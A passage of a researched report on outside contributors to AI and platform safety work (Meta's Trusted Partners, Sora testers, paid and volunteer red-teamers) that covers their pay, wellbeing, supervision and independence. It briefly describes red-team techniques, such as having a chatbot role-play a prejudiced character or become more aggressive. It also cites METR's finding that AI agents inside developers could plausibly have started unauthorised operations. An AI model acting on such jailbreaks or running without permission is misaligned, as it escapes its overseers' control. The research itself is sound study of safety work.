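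The partners reported death and rape threats, hacked accounts, hate speech and incitement to violence. They also advised Meta on its policies. Under one policy, Meta removes false claims that could lead to imminent violence, and it relies on partners to judge when a claim is both false and dangerous, which takes local knowledge. One partner explained that in its country a post urging people to "kiss" a named person was a call to kill him, but couldn't get Meta to act.

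Meta received about 1,000 reports a month through the channel, an average of roughly one every two weeks from each partner. But some partners reported every day, others once or twice a year, and several had given up on the channel. Many also passed on requests from journalists and activists who had no other way to reach the company, since most countries in the programme had only one or two partners.

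### The cost of waiting for a reply

Meta told Internews that it generally expected to deal with reports within one to five days. Almost all the partners interviewed had waited more than a month for some replies, and more than a third had waited several months. On 21 June 2022 Internews reported posts containing hate speech and incitement to violence against LGBT people. Meta replied 232 days later that the posts did not break its rules.

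The delays varied by country. After Russia's invasion in 2022, partners in Ukraine typically heard back from Meta within 24 to 72 hours. Partners in Ethiopia, where the Tigray war had killed hundreds of thousands of people, regularly waited weeks or months. Internews concluded that Meta could reply quickly when it assigned enough staff.

Slow replies also created more unpaid work. In one case Meta took about a month to ask for further details, and the partner had to go back through every distressing link. Some partners sent a second message to a personal contact at Meta over WhatsApp or Signal, which often got a faster answer, but organisations without such contacts could not do this. Meta accepted reports only from approved e-mail addresses, at most six in Internews' case, and reports from any other address disappeared without an error message. At one organisation, the only person with an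 approved address had left, and the successor learned of the channel just before an election, too late to complete the training properly.

Some partners also felt that their advice on policies and tools had been wasted. In 2018, one organisation told Meta what it needed from a safer way of reporting. Meta consulted it again only once it had a working prototype, and five years later the organisation barely used the tool. Meta cited the tool as an example of its deep consultation with partners. One partner wanted both sides to approve written notes of each consultation, so that partners could correct Meta if it misreported their advice.

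The work was often distressing, and in some countries it exposed staff to reprisals from armed groups or the state. One partner reported posts to Meta that falsely linked a man to the Islamic State, and Meta replied that the posts didn't break its rules. According to the partner, Meta removed them only after the man was murdered and the partner sent it a news report about the killing.

Two partners said they had stopped reporting because of delays or a lack of replies. But most of those interviewed were willing to keep working without pay if Meta ran the programme properly. They had joined to protect people, so a prompt decision was part of their reward. One partner recalled a Meta employee saying that the programme made no money and that partners shouldn't expect too much of it, and replying that fire escapes don't make money either.

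### Who paid for the partners' time

Most Trusted Partners are non-profits that depend on grants and donations. The most active ones had projects to monitor harmful content, funded by bodies such as the US State Department, USAID, the United Nations Development Programme and the European Commission. Taxpayers therefore paid some of the cost of keeping Meta's platforms safe. Protecting people from violence is a legitimate use of aid, but Meta also benefited.

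Internews puts the public money involved at "millions of dollars" but shows no calculation and did not count hours. If each report took two hours to find, document, translate and follow up, the partners would have spent 24,000 hours a year on reports, about as much as 14 full-time employees. At $30 an hour, that would cost $720,000, though both the hours and the wage are assumptions. The total could reach millions if reports took longer, if consultations and helping other groups took a lot of time, or if Internews meant a total over several years.

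Meta replied that such a small sample did not give a full or accurate picture of the programme. It also said that since 2021 it had donated to partners outside North America and Western Europe that used the channel consistently. About half of its partners in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East had received a donation. Meta described the donations as support for civil society, not payment for a service.

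None of the partners Internews interviewed had received money from this grants programme, which is odd if half of those eligible had. If 12 of the 24 came from the regions concerned and each had an even chance of a grant, the chance that none received one would be about 1 in 4,000. Internews' contacts may have differed from other partners, which would support Meta's criticism of the sample. Several organisations, including Internews, received other money from Meta, so some partners may also have received donations without connecting them with the programme.

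### What Meta's later figures show

Internews had asked Meta in June 2022 how quickly it answered reports, and Meta declined to provide the numbers. It agreed to publish some after its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, recommended in December 2023 that it assess its responses. Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025) compares two quarters:

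| Measure | April–June 2022 | April–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of content reported | Over 11,800 | Over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Pieces of content sent for further policy review | Over 40 | Over 600 |

A median of about one day and the partners' stories of waiting for months can both be true. In the 2022 quarter, 31% of cases took more than five days, and the median doesn't show how much longer those cases took. Internews' 232-day wait began in that quarter. Meta measures the time until it sends a final response and does not explain how it counts reports that never get one. Its figures support the view that the service improved. They also fit one partner's estimate, in the Internews review, that most of the partner's reports got an answer within five days and about a fifth took weeks or got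 none.

The amount of content reported roughly quadrupled in two years. Meta attributes this to the programme's expansion, conflicts such as the war between Israel and Hamas, and better training. The partners' workload probably grew too, though perhaps not fourfold, because one report can list many posts. Meta published figures on how long its own staff took, but not on how much time the partners spent.

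This case is limited as evidence about AI developers. A red-teamer usually provokes the harmful output herself, so nobody is in danger while she waits for a reply. A youth charity that warned a developer about a chatbot's effect on a particular teenager would be in a position closer to a Trusted Partner's. It too would give expert time to a company that alone decides whether and when to answer.

### The artists who leaked Sora

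Some outsiders who tested an OpenAI product without pay have protested publicly. In 2024 the company gave about 300 people early access to Sora, its unreleased video generator. C21Media reports that their role was to experiment with it, look for bugs and give feedback. On 26 November a group of them published an open letter and a page that let anyone use Sora.

Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote in *Dear Corporate AI Overlords* that OpenAI had invited them as early testers, red-teamers and creative partners, but that they had come to believe it mainly wanted artists to advertise the product. They complained that hundreds of people were doing unpaid work for a company worth $150 billion, and that only a few, chosen through a competition, would have their films screened. They also needed OpenAI's approval before sharing any video. They did not oppose AI in art, and they asked for "fair compensation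 to the artists".

OpenAI shut off access for all testers after about three hours. *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024) counts 217 videos that visitors made in that time. Elwes, one of the organisers, says the protesters knew they were giving up their access to Sora and any future OpenAI programme. Testers who had nothing to do with the leak also lost their access, at least temporarily.

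*OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) reports OpenAI's reply that participation was voluntary, with no obligation to use Sora or comment on it. A spokesperson said that hundreds of artists had helped OpenAI prioritise features and safeguards. The spokesperson also said that the company had been glad to give them free access and would keep supporting artists through grants, events and other programmes. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that OpenAI required testers only to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details secret.

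The artists complained that the arrangement was unfair, but the reply addressed only whether they had been coerced. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers' work had been useful and did not claim to have paid them for it. The testers did get free, unlimited use of a tool that few people could try, which was worth something, especially to artists who work with AI. The approval rule made that access less valuable, since artists build their reputations by showing their work.

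It is unclear how many testers agreed with the protest. The letter names fewer than twenty artists and collectives and mentions other anonymous testers. Quartz reports that more than 630 people had signed by the next morning, but the letter was open to the public, so most of them can't have been testers. *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (Domus, 2024), written by one of the testers, agrees with many of the letter's points but objects to its picture of the artists as naive pawns of a corporation.

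### What a prize pays per hour

A contest seems to offer more than free access does, because somebody will win money. If entrants share a prize pool *P*, and *n* of them each work for *h* hours, their average pay is

*average pay per hour = P ÷ (n × h)*

The Sora testers' letter gives no prize figure for the screening competition, so the formula can't be applied there. OpenAI did publish the pool for its 2025 red-teaming contest, which was $500,000. The numbers of entrants and hours below are assumptions, chosen to show how quickly the average falls:

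| Entrants (assumed) | Hours each (assumed) | Average pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | $50.00 |
| 1,000 | 40 | $12.50 |
| 5,000 | 40 | $2.50 |

Few entrants would earn close to the average. If ten winners shared the pool equally in the middle case, each would get $50,000, or $1,250 an hour, and the other 990 entrants would get nothing for a week's work. An organisation with a 1% chance in each contest could spend 400 hours entering ten of them and still have a 90% chance of earning nothing. A consultant with savings might accept that risk, but a small charity couldn't rely on such contests to pay its staff.

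The same $500,000 pool could instead pay people by the hour. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, the raters earned at least $15.50 an hour. At that rate, the pool would cover about 32,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for about 800 people, each of whom would earn $620 whether or not they found anything.

A developer may still have good reasons to prefer the contest. It wants to find a few rare and serious faults, it can't tell beforehand who will find them, and a prize attracts skilled people who wouldn't apply for work at $15.50 an hour. Losing entrants may also gain practice or a finding they can publish. Hourly pay suits work that the developer needs many people to do reliably, such as judging whether a chatbot's replies would make sense to teenagers in different countries.

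### Who can afford to take part

Unpaid work favours organisations that can spare someone to do it. If a charity with four employees lends one of them to a developer for a day a week, it gives up 5% of its working time. For an organisation with 200 employees, a day a week is 0.1%. The larger organisation may also have a lawyer to read the confidentiality agreement and a technology specialist who already follows the subject.

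Language adds to the burden. Participants in OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec had to read English. A small group that works in Amharic would need a colleague with good English, who may also be the person writing the grant applications. I infer from these demands that large, well-funded organisations that already work in English are the most likely to accept an unpaid invitation, but no study seems to have compared the organisations that accept with those that decline.

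Small groups in poor and dangerous places joined Meta's Trusted Partner programme without pay, often because their own communities were under threat. But Meta looked for partners with experience in monitoring social media, and the interviewed partners who reported most regularly had donors paying for their monitoring. Donors therefore influence what a company hears. If a grant pays for monitoring misinformation during elections, the staff will probably report a lot of it and have less time for threats against women. When the grant ends, the reports may stop.

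Large organisations also face obstacles other than money. The limit on e-mail addresses was hardest on groups that covered many countries, because employees with approved addresses had to file reports for colleagues who often knew the local situation better. A company could fix this at almost no cost.

### Deadlines and the freedom to refuse

For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed people who influence AI systems without having a direct contract with one: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. Each interview lasted about an hour, and each participant received a $25 gift card. The study does not cover developers' safety processes, and twelve people can't represent everyone in such roles, but it shows what demands on people's time look like from both sides.

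Katie (the study uses pseudonyms) used to label data on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. She noticed that many workers skipped long consent forms because reading them took time they could have spent earning money. When she was given a task tagging photographs of border crossings, she realised that her work might serve purposes she opposed. She stopped and began campaigning for data workers' rights, which she said takes "a lot of time and energy".

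Ajmani and colleagues use "agency" to mean people's capacity to influence both how they participate and what results from it. They argue that agency depends on informed consent, which Katie did not have when she started. They also question whether it is right to expect already overburdened activists to keep speaking up, and want researchers and designers to give them more support.

Spencer, a developer of AI tools for public services, wanted longer projects and more resources. He said it takes a long time to properly understand the constraints that people on the ground work under and to check his assumptions with them. Ajmani and colleagues note that such work conflicts with the fast pace of AI development.

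A longer timeline could help an unpaid organisation even if the work took just as many hours. Suppose a developer wants comments on a new feature that would take 20 hours to prepare. If it needs them within a week, a charity with four employees has to take one of them off other work for half the week. With three months' notice, the same employee could spend less than two hours a week on it, and the charity could ask its members what they think. But a longer process can also mean more meetings, in which case the charity would lose more time than it gained. Developers could avoid this by stating the expected hours as well as the deadline.

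Agency also includes being able to refuse work. Falen, a mental-health specialist whom a company pays to label data for its AI, can turn down a session she finds too hard and get another. Volunteers should in theory have even more freedom, as OpenAI pointed out to the Sora artists. An artist who stops testing a video generator loses little besides access to it. But if a country's only Trusted Partner stops reporting, the journalists and activists who rely on it may have no other way to reach Meta, so the partner's staff may feel obliged to continue.

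## What does the work do to participants, and who supervises and supports them?

Red-teamers have to imagine harmful exchanges and voice part of them, whereas content moderators deal with harm that other people have produced. A moderator who finds a message urging a teenager to starve herself reads it and removes it. To test whether a chatbot would send such a message, a red-teamer works out what a girl with an eating disorder might type and carries on until the chatbot encourages her.

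*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), an essay by researchers at Microsoft, describes how a tester may have to take on the persona of a harasser, a sex trafficker or a terrorist, invent a plan for that person and then judge the model's output. She may need to study such people beforehand to sound convincing. The job rewards a sinister imagination because she succeeds only when the model misbehaves. A helpline worker might be very good at it because she knows how frightened teenagers talk, but she would be drawing on her memories of real callers.

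### How playing a part could cause harm

Moderators and testers both risk vicarious trauma, the lasting psychological harm that can come from repeated exposure to other people's suffering or to violent material. Testers may also be more prone than moderators to moral injury, the guilt and shame people feel when they have done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs.

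Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red-teaming is a workplace hazard. They divided the tester's job into four parts, matched each part with a similar occupation, and looked at how people in that occupation protect themselves. They collected no new data. One of them, David Mohr, joined OpenAI's well-being council later in 2025.

| Part of the tester's job | Comparable occupation | What can go wrong | Safeguards to borrow |
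|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a malicious user | Actors | The role intrudes on the actor's own thoughts | Routines for leaving the role, and talking about it with others |
| Imagining who could be harmed | Mental health professionals | They lose compassion, or feel that the work is endless | A varied caseload and a sense of shared purpose |
| Recording what the model produced | Conflict photographers | Going over the material causes trauma | Personal limits on exposure, and staff who know the warning signs |
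| Repeating the process | Content moderators | Distress builds up | Less vivid displays and support from colleagues |

Some actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees developed similar symptoms. Drama teachers therefore use "de-roling", in which actors remind themselves who they are apart from the character. A tester who works at home could use a separate computer profile for her malicious persona and log out of it after each session. Conflict photographers sometimes think of disturbing images as radiation and track their dose. They write down their own warning signs, such as drinking more or missing deadlines, so they know when to stop.

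These comparisons are useful only if pretending to do harm affects people in a similar way to doing it. Pendse and colleagues cite studies of American veterans in which those who had killed had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), even after accounting for how much violence they had seen. But unlike those veterans, red-teamers know they are not hurting anyone.

A virtual-reality experiment comes closer to her situation. It repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which participants were told to give someone electric shocks for wrong answers, but used a virtual woman as the victim. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker, but still measurable, when she communicated only by text, as a chatbot does. Committing simulated cruelty can evidently be stressful at the time, but the experiment doesn't show that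 the stress lasts or makes anyone ill.

### What happened to content moderators

Gillespie and colleagues worry that AI companies will repeat the mistakes that social media companies made with moderators. Participants in AI safety work deal with much the same harms as moderators, including graphic violence, self-harm and child abuse. Social media companies first relied on their own employees' gut feelings about what to remove, then passed much of the work to contractors. Confidentiality agreements discouraged moderators from describing their conditions. Some developed PTSD, and several lawsuits followed. Most major platforms now offer mental health support and limit exposure to the worst material, but many were slow to do so.

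The essay is a warning based on this history, not a study of red-teamers. It is most useful on how support depends on a tester's position. An employee may get counselling through her company but be unable to refuse an assignment, while a volunteer can refuse but gets only the support the organiser chooses to provide.

More than 2,000 volunteers tried to make chatbots misbehave at the DEF CON conference in 2023, and the organisers had therapists on call. Nobody used them, which the organisers took as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues point out that people may avoid therapists because of stigma or because they don't realise they need help. A volunteer might also start to feel distressed only after she gets home.

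Moderators have avoided counsellors too. According to the research that Pendse and colleagues reviewed, some feared upsetting the counsellor with what they had seen, and others feared that their employer would find out what they said. One study found less distress among moderators who talked to colleagues and among those who had mental health services available, but using the services was not significantly associated with lower distress. Counselling may still help, since the most distressed people are probably the most likely to seek it.

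Pendse and colleagues suggest paying current and former moderators to support testers, keeping counsellors clearly separate from the company, and using exercises that don't require people to describe the material. Support from colleagues is harder to arrange for a charity's only tester, who may have signed a confidentiality agreement. Pendse and colleagues think such agreements may not cover feelings, which would let testers from different organisations talk about how the work affected them, though a charity would be wise to get that in writing.

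### Testing for a stereotype about yourself

The most detailed measurements of what red-teaming does to people with lived experience come from South Korea. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul to test chatbots for prejudice against people like themselves. (This is a different team from the one that studied how AI projects recruit participants.) Koreans use the derogatory term *jibangdae* for these universities, and employers, friends and potential spouses may look down on people who went there.

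The researchers advertised on two online forums and received 117 expressions of interest. They asked applicants about their experience of the stereotype and screened them for symptoms of trauma. They turned away seven who showed signs such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness, and gave them information about counselling.

Each participant had a 20-minute lesson on AI bias and red-teaming, filled in psychological questionnaires, and then spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot produce stereotypes. Most chose ChatGPT, and others chose Gemini, Copilot or Perplexity. They answered the questionnaires again straight afterwards, took a break with an optional breathing meditation, and gave an interview. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress throughout. Participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour, and could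 stop at any time without losing the payment. One ended the task ten minutes early.

Participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts (63%) successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 failures. They most often told the model to play a prejudiced character, which worked in 26 of 37 attempts. Asking it to become more aggressive worked all nine times.

Several participants based their prompts on their own lives. One had worked as a private tutor and had heard that parents in some districts wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He had the model play such a parent, gossiping to a friend after an interview. The model's output added insults that were not in his prompt, about the tutor looking shabby and lacking confidence.

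Participants rated their own success, and the experiment had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show that they found more faults than other testers would have. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did, so participants may notice things that others miss.

The questionnaires showed a clear psychological cost:

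| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size (*d*) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress, rated from 0 to 100 | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | 0.08 | 0.708 |

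The effect size, Cohen's *d*, compares the average change with how much the change varied from person to person:

*d = average change ÷ standard deviation of the changes = t ÷ √n*

Here *t* is the statistical test result and *n* is the number of participants. For distress, 4.81 ÷ √20 gives 1.08. The last two effect sizes in the table come from applying this formula to the published test results. If the changes followed a bell curve, a *d* of 1.08 would mean that about 86% of people were more distressed after the task than before it. A *d* of 0.47 would mean that about 68% came to think less well of their group, or of how others see it.

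The first three results are fairly secure for such a small study, but the fourth is weaker. When researchers test six outcomes, one may look significant by chance, and a strict correction would require a *p*-value below about 0.008. Kim and colleagues describe individual self-esteem as stable, but with 20 people a change is significant only if *d* reaches about 0.47, so they could easily have missed a modest fall.

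### Hurt, and keen to do it again

Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. They described a pounding heart, shame, exhaustion or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Some started to wonder whether the model was right, because they assumed its answers summed up what Korean society privately thought. One said of the model, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

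Failed attempts could also hurt participants. One felt ashamed of having tried to make the chatbot agree that *jibangdae* students were inferior, even though it had refused. Others found a refusal comforting, especially when the chatbot argued against the prejudice instead of citing its safety rules.

Yet most participants spoke positively about the experience and wanted to take part again. Fourteen said 45 minutes was too short. They were proud of their skill and surprised at how easily they could push the model into prejudice. Many also welcomed the chance to talk openly about discrimination they usually kept quiet about. They felt they were protecting other people, particularly children, from believing whatever a chatbot told them. A developer that excluded such people for their own good would deprive them of something they valued.

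The experiment had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the distress came from the personal subject and how much from 45 minutes of demanding work with offensive material. The researchers measured short-term distress, which is different from vicarious trauma, and did not follow up with participants to see how long the distress lasted. No participant reported sustained distress to the team, which offered contact details for free counselling for a week.

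It is also hard to say whether ordinary volunteers would fare better or worse. The screening removed some vulnerable people, and the trained observers may have prevented worse reactions. But the team deliberately recruited people whom the stereotype had hurt and told them to expect offensive content, which may have made them more likely to report distress.

### Junior staff with little support

Red-teamers may have no professional psychological support at work. *Organization Matters* reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Most of their companies offered no formal psychological support, so colleagues comforted one another or put up with the strain. One interviewee said his company gave some guidance in meetings but left employees responsible for their own mental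 health. Those who worked with images and video, particularly graphic or pornographic material, felt the most strain.

The researchers claim, based on the accounts of a few interviewees, that red-teaming often falls to students, recent graduates and women, who have little authority in their organisations. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers who defended the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

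The claim about women relies mainly on one interviewee's account of testing for AI-generated pornography. She said most of the testers were men at first. Some left or moved to other work after complaining that the testing affected them, including their sex lives, and managers gradually gave the task to women. According to the researchers, the managers considered women more stable and less likely to quit.

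Fifteen of the 17 interviewees were men, so the study can't show that women do most of this work. The researchers recruited participants through social networks and referrals, which also makes any estimate of proportions unreliable. Still, the account shows how a company can respond to complaints about a distressing task by finding people who complain less, without making the task safer.

One company in the study did look after the outside users who helped test the psychological therapy chatbot it was developing. If a user showed signs of distress, staff first arranged to talk face to face, then brought in a counsellor from an institution they worked with. The interviewee called this a duty because the users were helping the company.

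### Whose distress have researchers measured?

Most of the evidence about testers comes from paid workers. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI models, and interviewed 22. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red-teaming. All but one of the 67 worked full time, as employees or contractors. The team later held workshops with 14 people, one of whom identified as a volunteer AI tester.

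Much of what other researchers write about moral injury in red-teamers appears to come from this study. Pendse and colleagues cite it, for instance, for the finding that testers felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. *AURA*, *When Testing AI Tests Us* and the essay by Gillespie and colleagues also share a co-author, Jina Suh of Microsoft Research, so they shouldn't count as three independent confirmations that red-teaming causes moral injury.

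According to *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), research on how organisations can support people who do this work has concentrated on full-time moderators with formal contracts. Far less is known about crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online. The Korean participants were closer to civil society because they had lived experience, but they were also paid, and they took part as individuals in a university experiment.

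None of these studies measured the well-being of unpaid participants from civil society. Volunteers might cope better than employees because they can choose a cause they believe in and stop when they like. But they might cope worse if they have lived through the harm they are testing for or feel obliged to continue, as the staff of a country's only Trusted Partner might. Both seem plausible given the Korean results, in which the same people found the work meaningful and upsetting.

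### What developers offer external testers

Pendse and colleagues report that OpenAI, in its account of its external red-teaming, recognises the potential for psychological harm and stresses mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. In an early study, Anthropic gave well-being questionnaires to its red-teamers, several hundred crowdworkers, who reported feeling positive about the task. Gillespie and colleagues add that Anthropic consulted specialists in online safety about how to protect them.

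Organisers can also warn testers about sensitive content, encourage breaks, check their moods and let them choose subjects they can tolerate. These measures cost little, and a volunteer could benefit from all of them. A vague promise of "mental health resources" might mean anything from a web page to six months of counselling. A charity needs to know how many sessions its employee can have, who provides them and whether they continue after the testing ends.

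The research suggests some terms that a charity could ask for before it agrees to take part:

- *Freedom to stop.* A tester keeps her full fee if she ends a session early, as in the Korean experiment.
- *Confidential support.* She can talk to a counsellor who doesn't report to the developer, and the confidentiality agreement allows her to describe what upset her.
- *Credit for good answers.* Kim and colleagues want organisers to count a model's helpful replies as achievements too, so that testers don't succeed only when it insults them.
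- *News of results.* The developer tells her which safety features her work led to. Moderators felt most motivated when they knew that they had helped someone.

No study has tested these terms as a package. Kim and colleagues used several safeguards together and can't say which of them worked. They also note that close monitoring was feasible partly because they had few participants.

Wider use of automated testing won't necessarily make the work easier on people. Pendse and colleagues expect software to take over testing for the kinds of harm that are common in its training data, which would leave human testers to produce the rarer and possibly more disturbing material.

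### Managers and clinical supervisors

"Support" can mean line management or clinical supervision, which are different jobs. A line manager decides what an employee works on, checks how well she does it and approves her time off. A clinical supervisor is a trained practitioner who meets her regularly and in confidence to discuss how distressing work affects her. The manager can move the employee off a task, which the supervisor usually can't, but the employee may not want to tell the person who writes her appraisal that she has been having nightmares.

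An employee has to recognise that something is wrong before she contacts an on-call therapist, whereas clinical supervision takes place every month whether or not she has a problem. Regular supervision would avoid at least part of the difficulty at DEF CON, where nobody came forward.

Who does each job depends on how the tester takes part:

| Tester | Who manages the work | Who provides clinical supervision |
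|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee | A manager at the developer | The developer, if it offers any |
| Individual volunteer | The organiser sets the tasks, but she has no line manager | Nobody, unless the organiser offers it or she pays for it |
| Charity's employee | The charity's manager, although the developer sets the tasks | The charity, unless the developer agrees to |

These arrangements are likely if the parties agree nothing else, and they leave gaps. The charity's manager is responsible for the caseworker's welfare but may never see what she is testing, while the developer knows the material but may not notice that she has started to dread her sessions. A volunteer without a manager or supervisor has to judge for herself when to stop. That may be hard, since several of the Korean participants struggled after less than an hour to keep their distance from what the model told them.

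A charity that works with abused children or suicidal callers may already give its staff clinical supervision. A caseworker could discuss the testing in those sessions if the developer's confidentiality agreement permits it, but that would leave less time for her regular cases. Distress from the testing may also add to distress from her casework. Playing a suicidal teenager for an hour could affect her differently if she has spent the morning supporting a teenager who is suicidal.

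### Ninety-six hours become 126

Suppose a charity lends a developer one caseworker for 8 hours of testing a month, or 96 hours a year. Her manager spends an hour a month planning around the testing and checking on her, and she spends an hour and a half a month in clinical supervision. These figures are assumptions, and the right amount of supervision would depend on the material.

| Activity | Hours a month | Hours a year |
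|---|---|---|
| Testing | 8 | 96 |
| Manager's time | 1 | 12 |
| Caseworker's time in supervision | 1.5 | 18 |
| Total staff time | 10.5 | 126 |

Support adds 30 hours, or 31%, to the time spent testing. The caseworker is away from her usual work for 114 hours, counting testing and supervision. The charity may have to find someone to cover her shifts and also pay the supervisor. If cover costs $30 an hour and the supervisor charges $80, the charity pays $3,420 for cover and $1,440 for supervision. The total is $4,860 a year, or about $51 for each hour of testing, excluding the manager's time. If the charity can't afford cover, its clients lose 114 hours of help instead.

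Lending the caseworker for less time might not save as much as the charity hopes. If she tests for only 4 hours a month but needs the same support, the charity spends 30 hours a year on support for 48 hours of testing, which adds 63% to the testing time. Several charities could share a supervisor and hold group sessions, which would split the supervisor's fee and let their caseworkers support one another. Each caseworker would still need time to attend, and the developer would have to let them speak freely in front of the others.

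## Does payment solve the problem, or does it cost independence?

A developer could cover most of these costs. In the caseworker example, $51 per hour of testing would pay for someone to cover her work and for her clinical supervision, which is a small sum for a company the size of OpenAI. But a charity that accepts the money has a reason to keep the company happy, and the people it serves may wonder whose interests it has in mind. Refusing the money would not protect the charity if the pressure to please the company comes from something else.

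### The case for payment

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded in 2016 by Google, Microsoft and other technology companies, has published guidance that supports paying participants. Its members still include AI developers, alongside civil-society groups and universities. In the Partnership's *Making AI Inclusive*, Park (2022) argued that all participation is labour and that companies should recognise it as such. Like Sloane and colleagues, she includes indirect contributions. She reasons that a company should therefore ask people for their consent, let them refuse, and offer to pay those who agree.

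Park also asks developers to consider how they will credit participants, whether to share later profits with them, and whether participants can withdraw their contributions. A right to withdraw would give a charity some leverage, although a developer can remove the charity's name from a system card far more easily than the charity's advice from a trained model.

Payment also widens the range of people who can afford to take part. The task force behind the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* acknowledged that its members could devote time to the subject while earning more than a living wage, unlike many of the people whom companies consult. Most of the members identified as belonging to marginalised groups, which is modest evidence that people from such groups can do this work when somebody pays them.

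Developers had a part in this guidance, because the task force included experts from what the Partnership on AI calls its "Big Tech" partners. These companies have an interest in standards that are cheap to meet, so support for compensation from an organisation they belong to carries some weight. But the guidance is voluntary, and the Partnership on AI's advice for practitioners lists reputation and public relations among companies' reasons for consulting the public. A company that pays for the sake of its reputation will want something in return, and critics worry that it will be silence or praise.

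### What a charity could lose by accepting

A developer's payments can influence a charity even if no one threatens to withdraw them. Suppose a developer pays $50,000 a year to a charity with an income of $200,000. That is a quarter of the charity's budget, or roughly one salary, and the director will know whose job depends on it when she reads a draft report criticizing the developer. For a charity with an income of $10 million, the same payment is 0.5% of the budget, and losing it would be a minor problem.

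But a developer can withdraw access as well as money. Suppose that after each project it invites an organisation back with probability *p*. The organisation can then expect

*further projects = p ÷ (1 − p)*

If *p* is 90%, the organisation can expect nine more projects. Suppose one harsh report lowers the chance of the next invitation to 60%, after which the chance returns to 90%. The organisation can then expect 0.6 × (1 + 9), or six projects. At $10,000 a project, the report costs it an expected $30,000. An unpaid organisation would lose the same three projects, each a chance to examine a model and get a fault fixed. The percentages are assumptions, but the loss of access is the same whether or not there is a fee.

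The Partnership on AI advises developers to look for ways participants might feel compelled to give only positive feedback. No study appears to have compared what paid and unpaid outsiders tell AI developers, so nobody knows how much a fee adds to that pressure. OpenAI's well-being council objected furiously to adult mode, which shows that advisers chosen by a company can be critical in private. However, it is unknown whether OpenAI pays the council's members.

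### METR takes no fee but needs access

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, does not accept payment from AI companies for assessing the risks of frontier models. As of November 2026, it had not accepted any funding from AI companies, and its rules also exclude donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It is funded mostly by donations, and its funders include the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

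METR accepts "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and developers usually charge for them. In an earlier statement, METR described this kind of help as compute credits. Free tokens are worth money, but an evaluator has to run a model to test it, and if METR paid the usual price, its donors would be funding the companies it assesses. This justification is weaker for the tokens METR uses in its own research and engineering, where they may replace something it would otherwise have to buy.

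METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of unpublished information. They had no right to approve the public report, whereas earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. But each company could redact unpublished information about itself, and it could leave the pilot unannounced until it had approved the release of its information.

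METR took no fee, but it felt much the same pressure that critics expect a fee to create. It acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected these terms and some of its later decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful researcher might drop such claims anyway, so the relationship may have changed little in the report. METR stands by its conclusions, including the uncomfortable one that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations.

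Refusing fees did protect METR in one way, because no developer can cut its budget. Few organisations could afford the same rule. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it has to compete directly with the developers for staff. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. A helpline with four employees has no such donors. If every outsider had to refuse developers' money, the helpline would have to work unpaid or not take part, while METR could continue as before.

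### The coalition that did not name its funder

Companies can also gain endorsements from organisations they haven't paid. In late 2025 Common Sense Media, which had tested the teen version of ChatGPT, proposed a California ballot measure to restrict children's use of chatbots. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill that the non-profit co-sponsored. OpenAI then proposed a rival measure, which CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) describes as largely reflecting existing law.

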